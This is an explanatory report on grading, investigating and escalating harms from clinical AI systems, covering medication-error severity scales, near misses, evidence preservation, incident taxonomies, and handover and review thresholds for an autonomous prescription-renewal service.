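Suppose a hospital tells a 74-year-old man to stop taking rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, because he has had a bleeding stomach ulcer. Three weeks later, an automated service working from an old list of his medicines renews the prescription. A pharmacist catches the error, and the failure's severity grade depends on when the pharmacist catches it.

| When the pharmacist notices | WHO | AHRQ | NCC MERP |
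|---|---|---|---|
| Before handing over the tablets | Near miss, no harm | Near miss, no grade | B |
| The next day, when he has taken one tablet and a blood test finds no sign of bleeding | No harm | No harm or mild | D |
| A week later, when the ulcer has bled and he has needed a transfusion and an emergency procedure, though he then recovers fully | Severe | Mild | F or H |

If the pharmacist stops the prescription at the counter, none of the scales classifies the error as harmful. AHRQ records harm only for incidents that reached a patient, so it gives this error no grade, and a search of its data by severity will not find it.

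The blood test is harder to classify. The man has no symptoms, so WHO's grade is "none", and NCC MERP counts category D as an error without harm. AHRQ's mild grade includes an injury limited to extra monitoring, so it applies only if one needless tablet and a blood test amount to an injury. An English hospital following NHS England's *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019) would have recorded low harm, because extra observation was enough for that grade.

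The scales disagree most about the bleed. It is severe on the WHO scale because the man needed major treatment to save his life. It is mild on AHRQ's scale because he recovered and the harm was limited to extra treatment and the hospital stay. On the NCC MERP index it is F, or H if the reviewers think the transfusion sustained his life. A hospital that escalates every "severe" incident would investigate this one if it used the WHO scale, but might never discuss it if it used AHRQ's.

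Residual harm also confuses the staff who report it. In AHRQ's database, staff graded nearly a quarter of pressure ulcers as "no harm", apparently because the patient had recovered. AHRQ says a pressure ulcer is always at least mild harm.

If the man had died, the scales would have required different levels of proof that the drug killed him. His ulcer might have bled again even without the drug, so suppose reviewers put the chance that the drug caused his death at 40%. That is enough for NCC MERP's category I, which covers errors that "may have contributed" to a death, but not for WHO's top grade, which requires that the incident probably caused it.

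The service could also have made the opposite mistake and refused a renewal that the man needed. NCC MERP counts every error of omission as reaching the patient, so a wrong refusal can never be in category B, however quickly a pharmacist corrects it. On this index, a renewal service that approved too much and left pharmacists to catch the errors would look safer than one that refused too much.

Some errors may not appear in the medication figures. AHRQ's hospital data on medication errors exclude disputes over whether a drug was the right choice, such as a doctor's decision to prescribe despite a known interaction. An error caused by an old list would probably count, but if the service had known about the ulcer and judged the drug safe anyway, the same prescription might be excluded.

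### How well clinicians agree

Two people using the same scale can also grade the same incident differently. In *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, respondents graded nine scenarios, and fewer than 60% chose the same grade in three of them. Kappa was 0.47 for the 2012 version of the scale and 0.58 among more experienced raters. Respondents had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm, and a rule that escalates incidents graded "severe" or worse depends on telling moderate from severe.

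The closest evidence about AI comes from an experiment by Lopez and colleagues. Two clinicians independently graded the severity of 114 of its harmful steps on the WHO scale and agreed on 78.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa rises to between 0.81 and 0.88 with partial credit for near-agreement, which suggests that most disagreements were small. But the researchers wrote these steps for the study, and the clinicians had the full published case, whereas reviewers of a real incident often have an incomplete record. Nobody seems to have measured how well clinicians agree on the severity of real incidents involving AI.

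Software could do some of the grading. Bergamaschi and colleagues built an automatic grader that matched physicians' four-level ratings of treatment plans in 89% of 200 cases. However, they had tuned it on those same cases, and it rated departures from guidelines rather than injuries.

Lopez and colleagues settled disagreements by taking the more severe grade, and the Oregon Patient Safety Commission tells people to choose the higher grade when they can't decide. Suppose two graders work independently and each recognises 70% of severe incidents. Taking the higher grade reduces the share of severe incidents missed from 30% to 9%. It also increases false alarms. If each grader wrongly grades 10% of moderate incidents as severe, the combined rate is 19%. The extra false alarms seem acceptable when the grade is used only to decide whether someone takes a closer look, but not when it is used to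 switch off a system that patients rely on.

### Near misses and potential harm

All three scales were designed to grade actual harm. Potential harm is what the same error could have done to this patient or could do to the next one. Studies that grade a chatbot's advice on the WHO scale are using it for potential harm, since no patient has followed the advice. NHS England told hospitals to reserve "degree of harm" for the actual effect on the patient and to record local risk scores in a separate field. Without that separation, a count of severe incidents mixes actual injuries with potential ones.

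Broadly, a near miss is an incident that someone caught or that by luck did no harm. WHO uses the term only for incidents that did not reach the patient, such as when a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notices before the infusion starts. The same mistake is a "no harm incident" if the blood goes in but happens to be compatible, and a harmful incident if it is incompatible and the patient dies. The reason to prevent the mistake is the same in all three cases.

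The argument for treating a near miss like an injury is stronger for software than for people. A nurse who has connected the wrong blood once may never do it again, but a renewal service that relies on old lists will repeat its error for every patient whose list is out of date until somebody changes the service. If pharmacists catch nine in ten of these errors, one patient goes home with the drug for every nine near misses.

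What caught the error also matters. A prescribing error that the pharmacy's computer blocks every time is less worrying than one that a pharmacist caught because she remembered the patient. In AHRQ's data, reporters didn't know what had caught the error in three-quarters of near misses. When they did know, it was a built-in safeguard in 64% of cases and a staff member stepping in spontaneously in 26%. These reports are voluntary and may not be typical.

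Near misses are too common for a hospital to investigate each one fully. They account for about 125,000 of the medication reports in AHRQ's database, or 27%. Grading them by the worst possible outcome wouldn't rule out many, because almost any error with a blood thinner could kill someone. It is better to estimate what would probably have happened if no one had caught the error, and how many other patients the same fault could affect. Suppose 400 patients have out-of-date lists like the man's, and 1 in 20 would have a serious bleed if they took the drug. Without pharmacists, the fault would cause about 20 serious bleeds. If pharmacists catch nine errors in ten, it will still cause about two. A hospital can discover this risk from a single near miss, which deserves the same response as a serious bleed.

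Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Many mild harms and a few severe ones

If an autonomous service treats 100,000 patients, a mild harm that occurs in 1 in 200 affects 500 people, while a severe harm that occurs in 1 in 50,000 affects two. A rule that escalates only severe harm and death would catch the two severe cases but miss all 500 mild ones.

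That may not be the right priority, because the 500 mild harms outweigh the two severe ones unless a severe harm is more than 250 times as bad. None of the three scales can settle this, because they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. Most people would probably accept a day of mild nausea for each of 250 patients to prevent one disabling stroke, but they might not accept 250 falls.

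Gomez, Harré and colleagues argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that rules built around single events cannot detect mild, widespread harm. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. None of the ten incidents came from a clinical service, but one involved psychological harm to chatbot users, and no single conversation in that case was serious enough to trigger escalation.

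Grouping the conversations helped, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. It reports that the grouped incident passed the severity threshold of 4 out of 5, but also that the incident scored no higher than 3 in any category of harm and that the method had no way to combine categories.

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for mild harm that continues across a large population without a clear beginning or end. If its presence alone triggers escalation, the alerts never stop and people learn to ignore them, but without that trigger the harm goes unreported.

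### Tolerances for continuing harm

Gomez and colleagues borrow their solution from finance. Banks expect some fraud, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies and regulators first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and then set limits that trigger a report. A report might follow when harm spikes suddenly, keeps rising or crosses a fixed threshold.

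The paper itself shows why agreed categories are needed. It puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation" at about 500,000, but OpenAI's figure for signs of suicidal planning or intent alone is at least twice as high.

The proposal works well for the 500 mild harms. If they occur over a year, they average about 42 a month. With a monthly limit of 60, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 19 years. If the true rate rose by half, the count would reach the limit in the first month 64% of the time and within two months 87%.

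A yearly limit works badly for the two severe harms. A limit of five a year would cause a false alarm in about one year in twenty, but if the true rate doubled from two to four, the count would still stay below the limit in 63% of years. Rare, severe harms still need a rule that makes someone review every case, so a clinical service needs these event triggers as well as tolerances.

A more serious weakness is that a baseline can itself be harmful. Gomez and colleagues write that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in harm, not its presence. But the usual settings on implanted defibrillators increased deaths for years without any abnormal change, because they had done so from the start. Under a limit based on the system's own past, those deaths would have counted as normal. For a clinical system, the limit should come from the comparator and from the harm that the maker declared acceptable.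 If usual care would mildly harm 300 of the 100,000 patients, 500 is too many, however steady the number is. The proposal's fixed thresholds could be set this way, and in medicine they should usually take priority over the baseline.

Even a sensible baseline can drift. If the service recalculates it every year and harm rises by 10% a year, no single year looks unusual, but after five years the rate is 61% higher. The original limit should stay in force until someone gives a reason to change it.

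The count also depends on how hard anyone looks for harm. A service that starts phoning patients will find more harm than it did when it waited for complaints, so it may exceed its limit even if it harms patients no more often. If exceeding the limit brings an investigation, the operator has a reason not to phone. Gomez and colleagues recognise a similar problem, that developers hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report it. An outside body could reduce the problem by specifying how the operator must look for harm as well as setting the limit.

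The paper cautions that there may be too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines. This matters less for a clinical service, which can measure its own baseline because it knows how many patients it treats and can follow them up.

### One fault, many patients

Suppose a faulty update makes a prescription renewal service ignore kidney function for two days, and it prescribes too much of a blood thinner to 40 patients. Pharmacists stop 34 of the prescriptions, four patients take the drug without harm, and two have serious bleeds. This could be counted as one severe incident or as 40 incidents, most of them harmless.

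Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a failure that harms 40 patients is one incident or 40, and existing definitions differ. WHO defines an incident by its potential or actual harm to "a patient", which suggests 40. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes a "series of events" that harms a group, which allows the failure to count as one. According to Gomez and colleagues, European rules for finance require firms to combine related computer failures that share a root cause.

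AHRQ's *Users' Guide and Glossary* (2022), written for reports of diagnostic errors, counts a series of missed chances to diagnose one patient's illness as a single event, which ends when someone pursues or finds the right diagnosis. If three clinicians in turn overlook a woman's eye disease, the guide counts one event. It defines each step in the series by what a treating clinician concluded, so it is unclear how to count an error that software made alone.

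An operator can look safer by choosing whether to merge the 40 cases or count them separately. Merging them reduces the number of incidents, while keeping them separate reduces their average severity and may make each pharmacist's report look trivial. Both counts are necessary, as the Abbott sensor recall shows: one faulty production line was involved, but there were hundreds of reported injuries.

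A workable rule is to keep one record for each patient and another for the fault, with all the patient records attached. The patient records hold the severity grades and are used to calculate rates. Escalation is based on the fault record, which lists the worst grade, the number of patients at each grade and the number still at risk. In the example, the fault record would read "two severe, four no harm, 34 near misses", and it would go to someone senior even if the two bleeds had not happened.

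At first nobody knows whether two errors share a cause, so reviewers can group them provisionally by software version and type of error, then split the group if the causes turn out to differ. The fault record should stay open until someone has repaired the fault and checked that the repair works. If the same error returns, it should get a new record, because the failed repair is a separate problem.

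Some errors have no identifiable fault in common, such as the misses that the maker of the retinal software declared in advance. Each missed patient still needs a record, but the total number of misses should be judged against an acceptable limit.

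## Reconstructing an event and classifying its cause

A severity grade records how badly a patient fared, but not why. To find the cause, an investigator has to work out what the system received, what it produced and what people did next. Some of the evidence for this disappears within seconds and more within weeks, so staff should save it before anyone has decided what went wrong.

### What to save at once

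| Evidence | What to save | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's words, data from the record with their dates, and any documents or hidden instructions that the software added | It disappears when the request ends, unless someone has logged it |
| Output | The whole answer, dose or score, with any warnings | The hospital or vendor deletes it on schedule |
| Version and settings | The exact model version, its standing instructions, thresholds and other settings | The vendor updates the model, perhaps without notice |
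| Interface | A picture of what the user saw | The next release changes the screen |
| Logs | Times, error messages and exchanges with other software | Automatic deletion |
| Action taken | What the patient, clinician, pharmacist or device did next | People forget |
| Outcome | Symptoms, test results, treatment and any later harm | The patient seeks care elsewhere |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence about AI systems by how quickly it disappears and advise collecting the shortest-lived first. The contents of the chips' memory disappear almost immediately, and hospitals have no realistic way to capture them. Next is the full text given to the model, which may include passages retrieved from other documents as well as the user's message. Logs last longer, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)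 and training data last longest. A hospital should stop automatic deletion on the day it learns of an incident and ask the vendor in writing to do the same.

The age of an input matters as much as its value. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe BEACON, software that warns of organ failure in a Swiss intensive care unit. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, its average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The software had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they aren't worried. An investigator who had saved only the score would see a patient who seemed to be recovering, when in fact the patient's circulation was about to fail.

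BEACON's developers had expected such an effect, but testing before launch suggested it was minor. Noori and colleagues found its true size with MedLog, their proposed standard for recording every use of a medical AI system. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and place, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. The software opens the record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes, and staff can add the outcome months later.

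One New York hospital group produced 2.9 million of these records in eight months. A hospital can save space by keeping the intermediate steps for only a sample of decisions, but those steps will then usually be missing for a decision later found to have hurt someone.

### What only the vendor holds

A hospital that buys an AI system can save its own inputs and logs, but usually not the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for the company to keep nothing. A clinic that reviews its decisions monthly could easily find a harmful one only after the vendor had deleted its copy of the inputs and outputs.

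The vendor may also have replaced the model by then. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outside investigators have no established way to prove which version, settings and documents produced a given output. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but doesn't define such a proof. An outsider therefore has to take the vendor's word for the version, or assume that today's model behaves like the one that caused the harm.

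The same model can give different answers to the same question. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged repeated runs of a language model that extracted facts about sepsis patients from their notes. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. So one safe answer on a rerun proves little. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, it takes 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

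### AI Morbidity and Mortality

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, at which they go through deaths and complications to learn from them. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, adapt the idea to errors and near misses involving clinical AI. Their review has five steps:

1. Someone notices a problem through a staff report, a chart review, monitoring or an audit.
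2. A clinician fills in a short form. It covers the tool, the user's role, the clinical situation, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or possible harm.
3. Staff preserve the evidence. Investigators add technical details where they can, such as the model version, the approved and actual uses, the source of the data, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem.
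4. A panel of clinicians, informatics specialists and safety staff reconstructs the event and classifies it.
5. The panel assigns a corrective action, with an owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan.

The second and third steps should start together because the evidence disappears quickly. The review goes ahead even if the logs are missing or nobody knows the model version. Without this rule, a vendor or hospital could avoid review by keeping poor records. The panel records any missing information as a weakness that needs its own correction.

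To reconstruct the event, the panel follows the whole path from the patient's record through the input, output, screen, user's interpretation and action to the effect on care. It looks for each point where the risk entered or someone could have stopped it. Mui and colleagues call this tool-in-loop attribution and intend it to replace the choice between blaming the software and blaming the clinician.

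NarxCare, a program that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids, shows why blaming either the doctor or the software can mislead. Doctors can in theory override the score, but *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that many states require them to consult the program before prescribing, and that police in some states can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore follow the score and refuse drugs to patients in real pain. Retraining the doctors or adjusting the score would not remove that fear.

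The panel then classifies the event in four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI or the surrounding workflow produced the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the remedy.

### The methotrexate refill

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. In one case Mui and colleagues use to demonstrate their method, a 54-year-old woman with the disease has just joined a primary care practice. Records from her previous clinic list 10 mg of methotrexate but not how often she takes it. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and she asks for a refill with the same instructions. Her blood count and liver tests are normal.

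The physician gives these facts to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, which recommends refilling 10 mg daily, with routine monitoring and new blood tests in six weeks. If the intended dose was 10 mg a week, the refill would provide seven times the intended amount. That could damage her liver and the lining of her mouth and gut, and leave her with too few blood cells to fight an infection. A safe answer would have identified the daily dose as a dangerous error and advised checking it before any refill.

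| Part | Classification by Mui and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records from the previous clinic, together with a bottle that said daily |
| Mechanism | The AI deferred to a wrong outside source and did not recognise a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | An unsafe recommendation that could cause severe harm if the physician accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on how often methotrexate is prescribed, a step to verify the medication list, warnings when outside records of high-risk drugs are incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar refills |

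The automatic check is the strongest of these remedies because a fixed rule can stop every daily prescription of methotrexate for arthritis. Another instruction would be a weak remedy, since the model already failed to follow its standing instruction to name any missing information on which its recommendation depended. In an autonomous service, the rule would have to block the prescription and pass the case to a clinician, because no clinician would be there to read a warning on the screen.

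The list of remedies also omits telling the pharmacy or clinic responsible for the label. The dangerous instruction was on the bottle before the AI was involved, and the same mistake may have been made for other patients. Somebody should also ask the woman how she has been taking the tablets. Her normal blood tests don't prove she has been taking them correctly, because she may have only just started the bottle.

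### Twenty agreements out of twenty

The methotrexate case is a written vignette and involved no patient. Mui and colleagues tested their classification on five such vignettes, all about medicines. Four used Claude Opus 4.7 and one used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two clinicians independently classified each vignette in four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications. The paper gives their initials as SB and PM, which match two of its four authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui.

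Perfect agreement between two people who helped develop a method is weak evidence of how strangers would use it. The sample is also tiny. Even if the 20 classifications were independent, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%, using the same 95% bound as for a clean sample of decisions. If reviewers who agree about one part of a case tend to agree about the rest, there are effectively only five observations, and the bound is 45%. The paper has no fixed list of categories and no rule for deciding when two differently worded answers agree.

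The failures in the vignettes were also easy to attribute. Each vignette begins with a bad answer from a model, so none tests whether reviewers can distinguish a software fault from a confusing screen or a lost message. In most of them, the "mechanism" just restates the error. For example, a model recommended a common antibiotic to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, and the reviewers classified the mechanism as a failure to recognise the interaction, which was already obvious from the output.

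Investigators need an experiment to test a proposed mechanism. In the methotrexate case, they could run the input 50 times with the bottle's instruction and 50 times without it. If the dangerous answer almost never appeared in the second set, that would be good evidence that the model had relied on that instruction.

Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method in practice. The form is still worth using because its fields capture facts that ordinary incident reports omit. Hospitals will have to use the method on real events to show whether the four-part classification is reliable and whether the reviews prevent repeat errors. The University of York plans a rehearsal in which regulators and clinicians would investigate an invented failure together.

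### Why it happened and what harm it did

A hospital classifies an event to decide what to change. Researchers who compare thousands of events need broader categories that fit any AI system. Sidhu and colleagues divide existing taxonomies into those that record why an incident happened and those that record what harm it did.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which classifies incidents by the system's purpose, the technology behind it and the technical causes of the failure. Reviewers can add categories as they need them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) includes a much simpler causal taxonomy, which classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after the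 system went into use.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents a framework for classifying harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, and distinguishes "harm events", which happened, from "harm issues", which could have. Harm counts only if it would not have occurred had the AI been absent or behaved differently. MIT's domain taxonomy, also from Slattery and colleagues, has seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from discrimination to failures of the AI system itself.

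Suppose that an autonomous renewal service had renewed the daily methotrexate, and the woman had taken it and gone to hospital with a dangerously low blood count. The four taxonomies could classify the event like this:

| Taxonomy | Records | Possible classification |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Why | Goal: renewing prescriptions. Method: large language model. Failure: poor handling of missing information |
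| MIT causal | Why | Caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| CSET | What harm | Harm event: tangible harm to physical health |
| MIT domain | What harm | Lack of capability or robustness |

The last row doesn't mention an injury. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that MIT's domain taxonomy sorts types of risk and has no category for physical harm, so it fits awkwardly among the harm taxonomies. A clinical service that used it alone could not count its injured patients. The service could count them with CSET's framework, and the version of that framework for incident databases would classify the event as a near miss if a pharmacist had stopped the prescription.

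The MIT causal labels are too broad to help a hospital choose a remedy. "Caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment" would fit almost every chatbot failure described so far. Reviewers could also reasonably choose "other" instead of "AI" as the cause. The "other" category includes harm from the interaction of people and software, and people wrote the label and the incomplete record. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outside reviewers make the same choices.

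Hoffmann's more recent scheme is more useful here because its categories point to different remedies. It divides unintentional harm into AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where it is used. Integration harm is close to a failure of purpose without a malfunction. If a doctor had approved the daily methotrexate, the case would involve a failure of oversight as well as an AI failure.

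These schemes can be used together. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's harm taxonomy, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, and both MIT taxonomies. Software now does much of the classification, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a language model has classified 1,600 incidents. In Mylius's early spot checks of this approach, about one in five severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points, so the totals can suggest patterns, but the ratings shouldn't be used to decide individual cases.

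### Blameless review and its critics

Mui and colleagues want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". A physician who nearly accepted a dangerous recommendation may be the only person who knows about it, and is less likely to report it if the report could end a career. Blame can also end an investigation too early. If the hospital in Tyler had stopped at blaming the operator for pressing the key to proceed, the fault in the Therac-25 would have remained.

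The objection to a review that blames nobody is that it may let makers and managers escape responsibility. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home care hours for people with disabilities. Many lost hours although their needs had not changed, and they complained. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

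A hospital's review panel has no such power over a vendor. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to share what their own investigations find. In the United States, the law may also protect the review's papers as confidential safety work. This confidentiality encourages staff to be candid, but it can keep the findings from the patient who was hurt.

Mui and colleagues try to meet the objection by requiring the panel to be independent of AI developers and vendors. They also want the panel to have authority to assign corrective actions to a vendor, and a set threshold for escalating cases to hospital leaders or regulators. These are good rules, but the authority over vendors means little unless the hospital's contract provides for it.

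Protection from blame makes much more sense for the people who report errors than for organisations. A panel can decline to judge a nurse's competence and still record that a vendor knew of a fault in March and told the hospital in June. The original logs should stay outside the confidential file so that patients, regulators and courts can seek them. A blameless review shouldn't try to settle legal fault or prevent others from doing so.

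### When the cause stays uncertain

Some investigations will end without a clear cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats such uncertainty as unavoidable in incident records. Pittaras and McGregor have reviewers mark every label as "known" or "potential" and explain the choice. In their first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". They also found an average of nearly four technical causes per incident, so reviewers using a form with room for one cause would have to leave most of them out.

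The two labels stand for near certainty and above-average certainty, which leaves no place for a weakly supported cause that still needs checking. A clinical record should include such causes too, with the evidence for each and what would settle the question. Suppose that the vendor of the renewal service had updated its model three days before the methotrexate error, and the clinic had saved the input and output. With invented test results, the record might read:

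| Possible cause | Evidence so far | Confidence that it contributed | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the bottle's label | Dangerous answer in 18 of 50 reruns with the label and 1 of 50 without | High | A repeat test by someone independent |
| The previous clinic's record lost the word "weekly" in transfer | The record that arrived has no schedule | Medium | The clinic's original record |
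| The vendor's update made the error more likely | The timing alone | Low | The same reruns on the old version |

All three could be true, so the confidence levels needn't add up to 100%. The record should also allow for the possibility that nothing broke, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list among the causes.

They also suggest grading confidence by access to the evidence. In their example, the vendor's findings from inside the model get high confidence, those of the organisation using it get medium, and those of an outside regulator with only the outputs get low. Access limits what anyone can show, but the party with the most access often has the most to lose. AECL had the Therac-25's code and denied the fault, while a hospital physicist demonstrated it from the keyboard. A vendor's finding should therefore count as high confidence only after someone independent has checked its evidence.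 Until then, the record should name the vendor as the source and set a date for reviewing the finding.

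## Handing over patients and stopping the system

An organisation often has to protect patients before anyone knows why a system failed. The usual way to protect a single patient is handover, in which the system passes the case to a clinician. If the same problem could hurt other patients, someone also has to decide whether to restrict the system, return it to an earlier version or stop it.

### When to hand over

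The table proposes handover triggers for an autonomous service that renews prescriptions.

| Trigger | Example | When a clinician should act | What the patient should hear meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag symptom (a sign of a possible emergency) | Black stools in someone taking a blood thinner | Within minutes | Seek emergency care now, without waiting for the clinic |
| Conflicting data | A hospital letter stops a drug that is still on the medicine list | Before the next dose | The clinic has not renewed the drug and will call today about the next dose |
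| Low confidence or a missing fact | No kidney test in the past year | Before the tablets run out | What is missing and when the clinic will decide |
| Request from the patient or a pharmacist | A pharmacist questions the dose | The same day, or sooner if the pharmacist asks | Who will call, and when |

These times depend on how soon a wrong decision could hurt the patient. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, takes a similar approach. Its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) rates the risk of AI tools partly by how much time there is to intervene if the output is wrong.

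The handover is complete only when a named clinician has accepted the case. If nobody accepts it in time, the system should try the next clinician on the list. Until someone accepts, the patient should be able to tell that the request is still waiting, because a patient who hears nothing may assume the tablets are on their way.

Low confidence is the least reliable of these triggers. The chatbots tested on psychiatric emergencies were highly confident even when they undertriaged. Disagreement between repeated runs on the same request may be a better signal. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, five runs will disagree in about 41% of cases. But repetition won't expose an error that the model makes every time.

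A second model could also trigger handovers, though it might send clinicians far too many cases. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with physicians who rated the same clinical decisions. The judge classed 50.0% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, while the physicians classed 23.5% that way. Agreement between them was low (kappa 0.21), so the judge often flagged different decisions as well as more of them.

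### Setting the threshold

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe to approve. The service can use a cautious setting or a lenient one, with these illustrative results:

| | Cautious setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handed over | 280 | 100 |
| Unsafe requests among them | 19 | 15 |
| Unsafe requests approved without review | 1 | 5 |
| Safe requests delayed | 261 | 85 |

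The cautious setting takes 180 more reviews to catch four more unsafe requests, or 45 reviews for each one. At five minutes a review, each extra catch takes a clinician nearly four hours. If one unsafe renewal in 20 causes serious harm, preventing one serious harm takes 900 extra reviews, or 75 hours. That could be worthwhile for a blood thinner but probably isn't for a mild skin cream, where serious harm would be much rarer, so the service should use different thresholds for different drugs.

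Delays can hurt patients too. The cautious setting delays 176 more safe requests, and its advantage disappears if an average delay does more than 1/44 of the harm of an average unsafe renewal. A delay could plausibly do that much harm to a patient who has run out of an epilepsy drug.

So far the example assumes that clinicians recognise every unsafe request they see. If they recognise 80% under the lenient setting, they stop 12 of the 15 unsafe requests. The cautious setting gives them nearly three times as many requests to review, and only about one in 15 is unsafe, instead of one in seven. If the extra work and the long runs of safe requests made them recognise less than 63% of unsafe requests, they would stop fewer than 12 of the 19, and the cautious setting would protect patients less than the lenient one despite requiring more work.

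### Whether clinicians correct the errors

Such a fall is realistic because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. According to Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani says physicians missed errors in AI-drafted messages because people are generally bad at tasks that require constant vigilance. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations, more than half, got past clinicians and into the final clinical notes. These figures don't measure how many patients were hurt.

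In other studies, AI advice improved doctors' plans, but mainly by supplying missing steps. A reviewer has the harder task of finding the fault in a plan that already looks complete. It may help to show the reviewer the facts about the patient and the reason for the handover first, and to withhold the system's recommendation until the reviewer has made a decision.

There is less evidence on delayed review, in which a clinician checks the system's work some time later. Bergamaschi and colleagues list one randomised study of delayed physician oversight of a conversational AI among the research on doctors working with these systems. The value of delayed review depends largely on whether the decision takes effect before the review. If the patient gets no tablets until a clinician has checked the request, the patient waits longer, but the review can still prevent harm. If the pharmacy dispenses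 at once and the clinician reads the record a week later, the patient may already have taken seven doses. This second kind of review can detect failures but should not count as approval.

Even when a clinician notices an error, the system may not recover from it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 300 cases, most of them heart patients admitted to hospital. They released each patient's information in stages and had AI systems decide at each stage what to do next. When a system made its first serious error, the researchers continued the case from that point with different kinds of feedback. Physicians then rated what happened after 150 of these errors.

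| After the first error | Told only that the decision was rejected | Given the problem, the right action and the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone and the new decision at least defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

An approve-or-reject button therefore gives weak control over a system that will go on making decisions about the same patient. Explaining the error worked much better than only rejecting the decision, but new unsafe problems followed more often. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on the correction after new test results had made it out of date. Only 39.6% of explained errors led to a fully safe recovery, meaning that the error was gone and no new unsafe problem appeared in the next two stages.

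The researchers supplied the corrections, so the audit doesn't measure how often clinicians would notice the errors. If reviewers noticed one error in four, as in Ratwani's simulations, and explained each one as well as the researchers did, very roughly one error in ten would end in a safe recovery. In two of the three sets of cases, the researchers tested only open models that they could run themselves, and stronger systems might do better.

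Reviewers who look only at the final answer will also miss many potentially harmful decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system in the audit, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the cases from a Chinese hospital. In 35.2% of those successes, it had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

After a handover, the clinician should make the decision and keep the case. Sending the case back to the software with a correction is reasonable only if someone will review it again when new information arrives.

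### Escalating from one patient to the whole system

In 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It tells hospitals to treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient safety events. Hospitals should have a process for reporting them to leadership and vendors, and should keep the board informed. The sections on governance and monitoring set no deadlines and don't specify who may switch a tool off.

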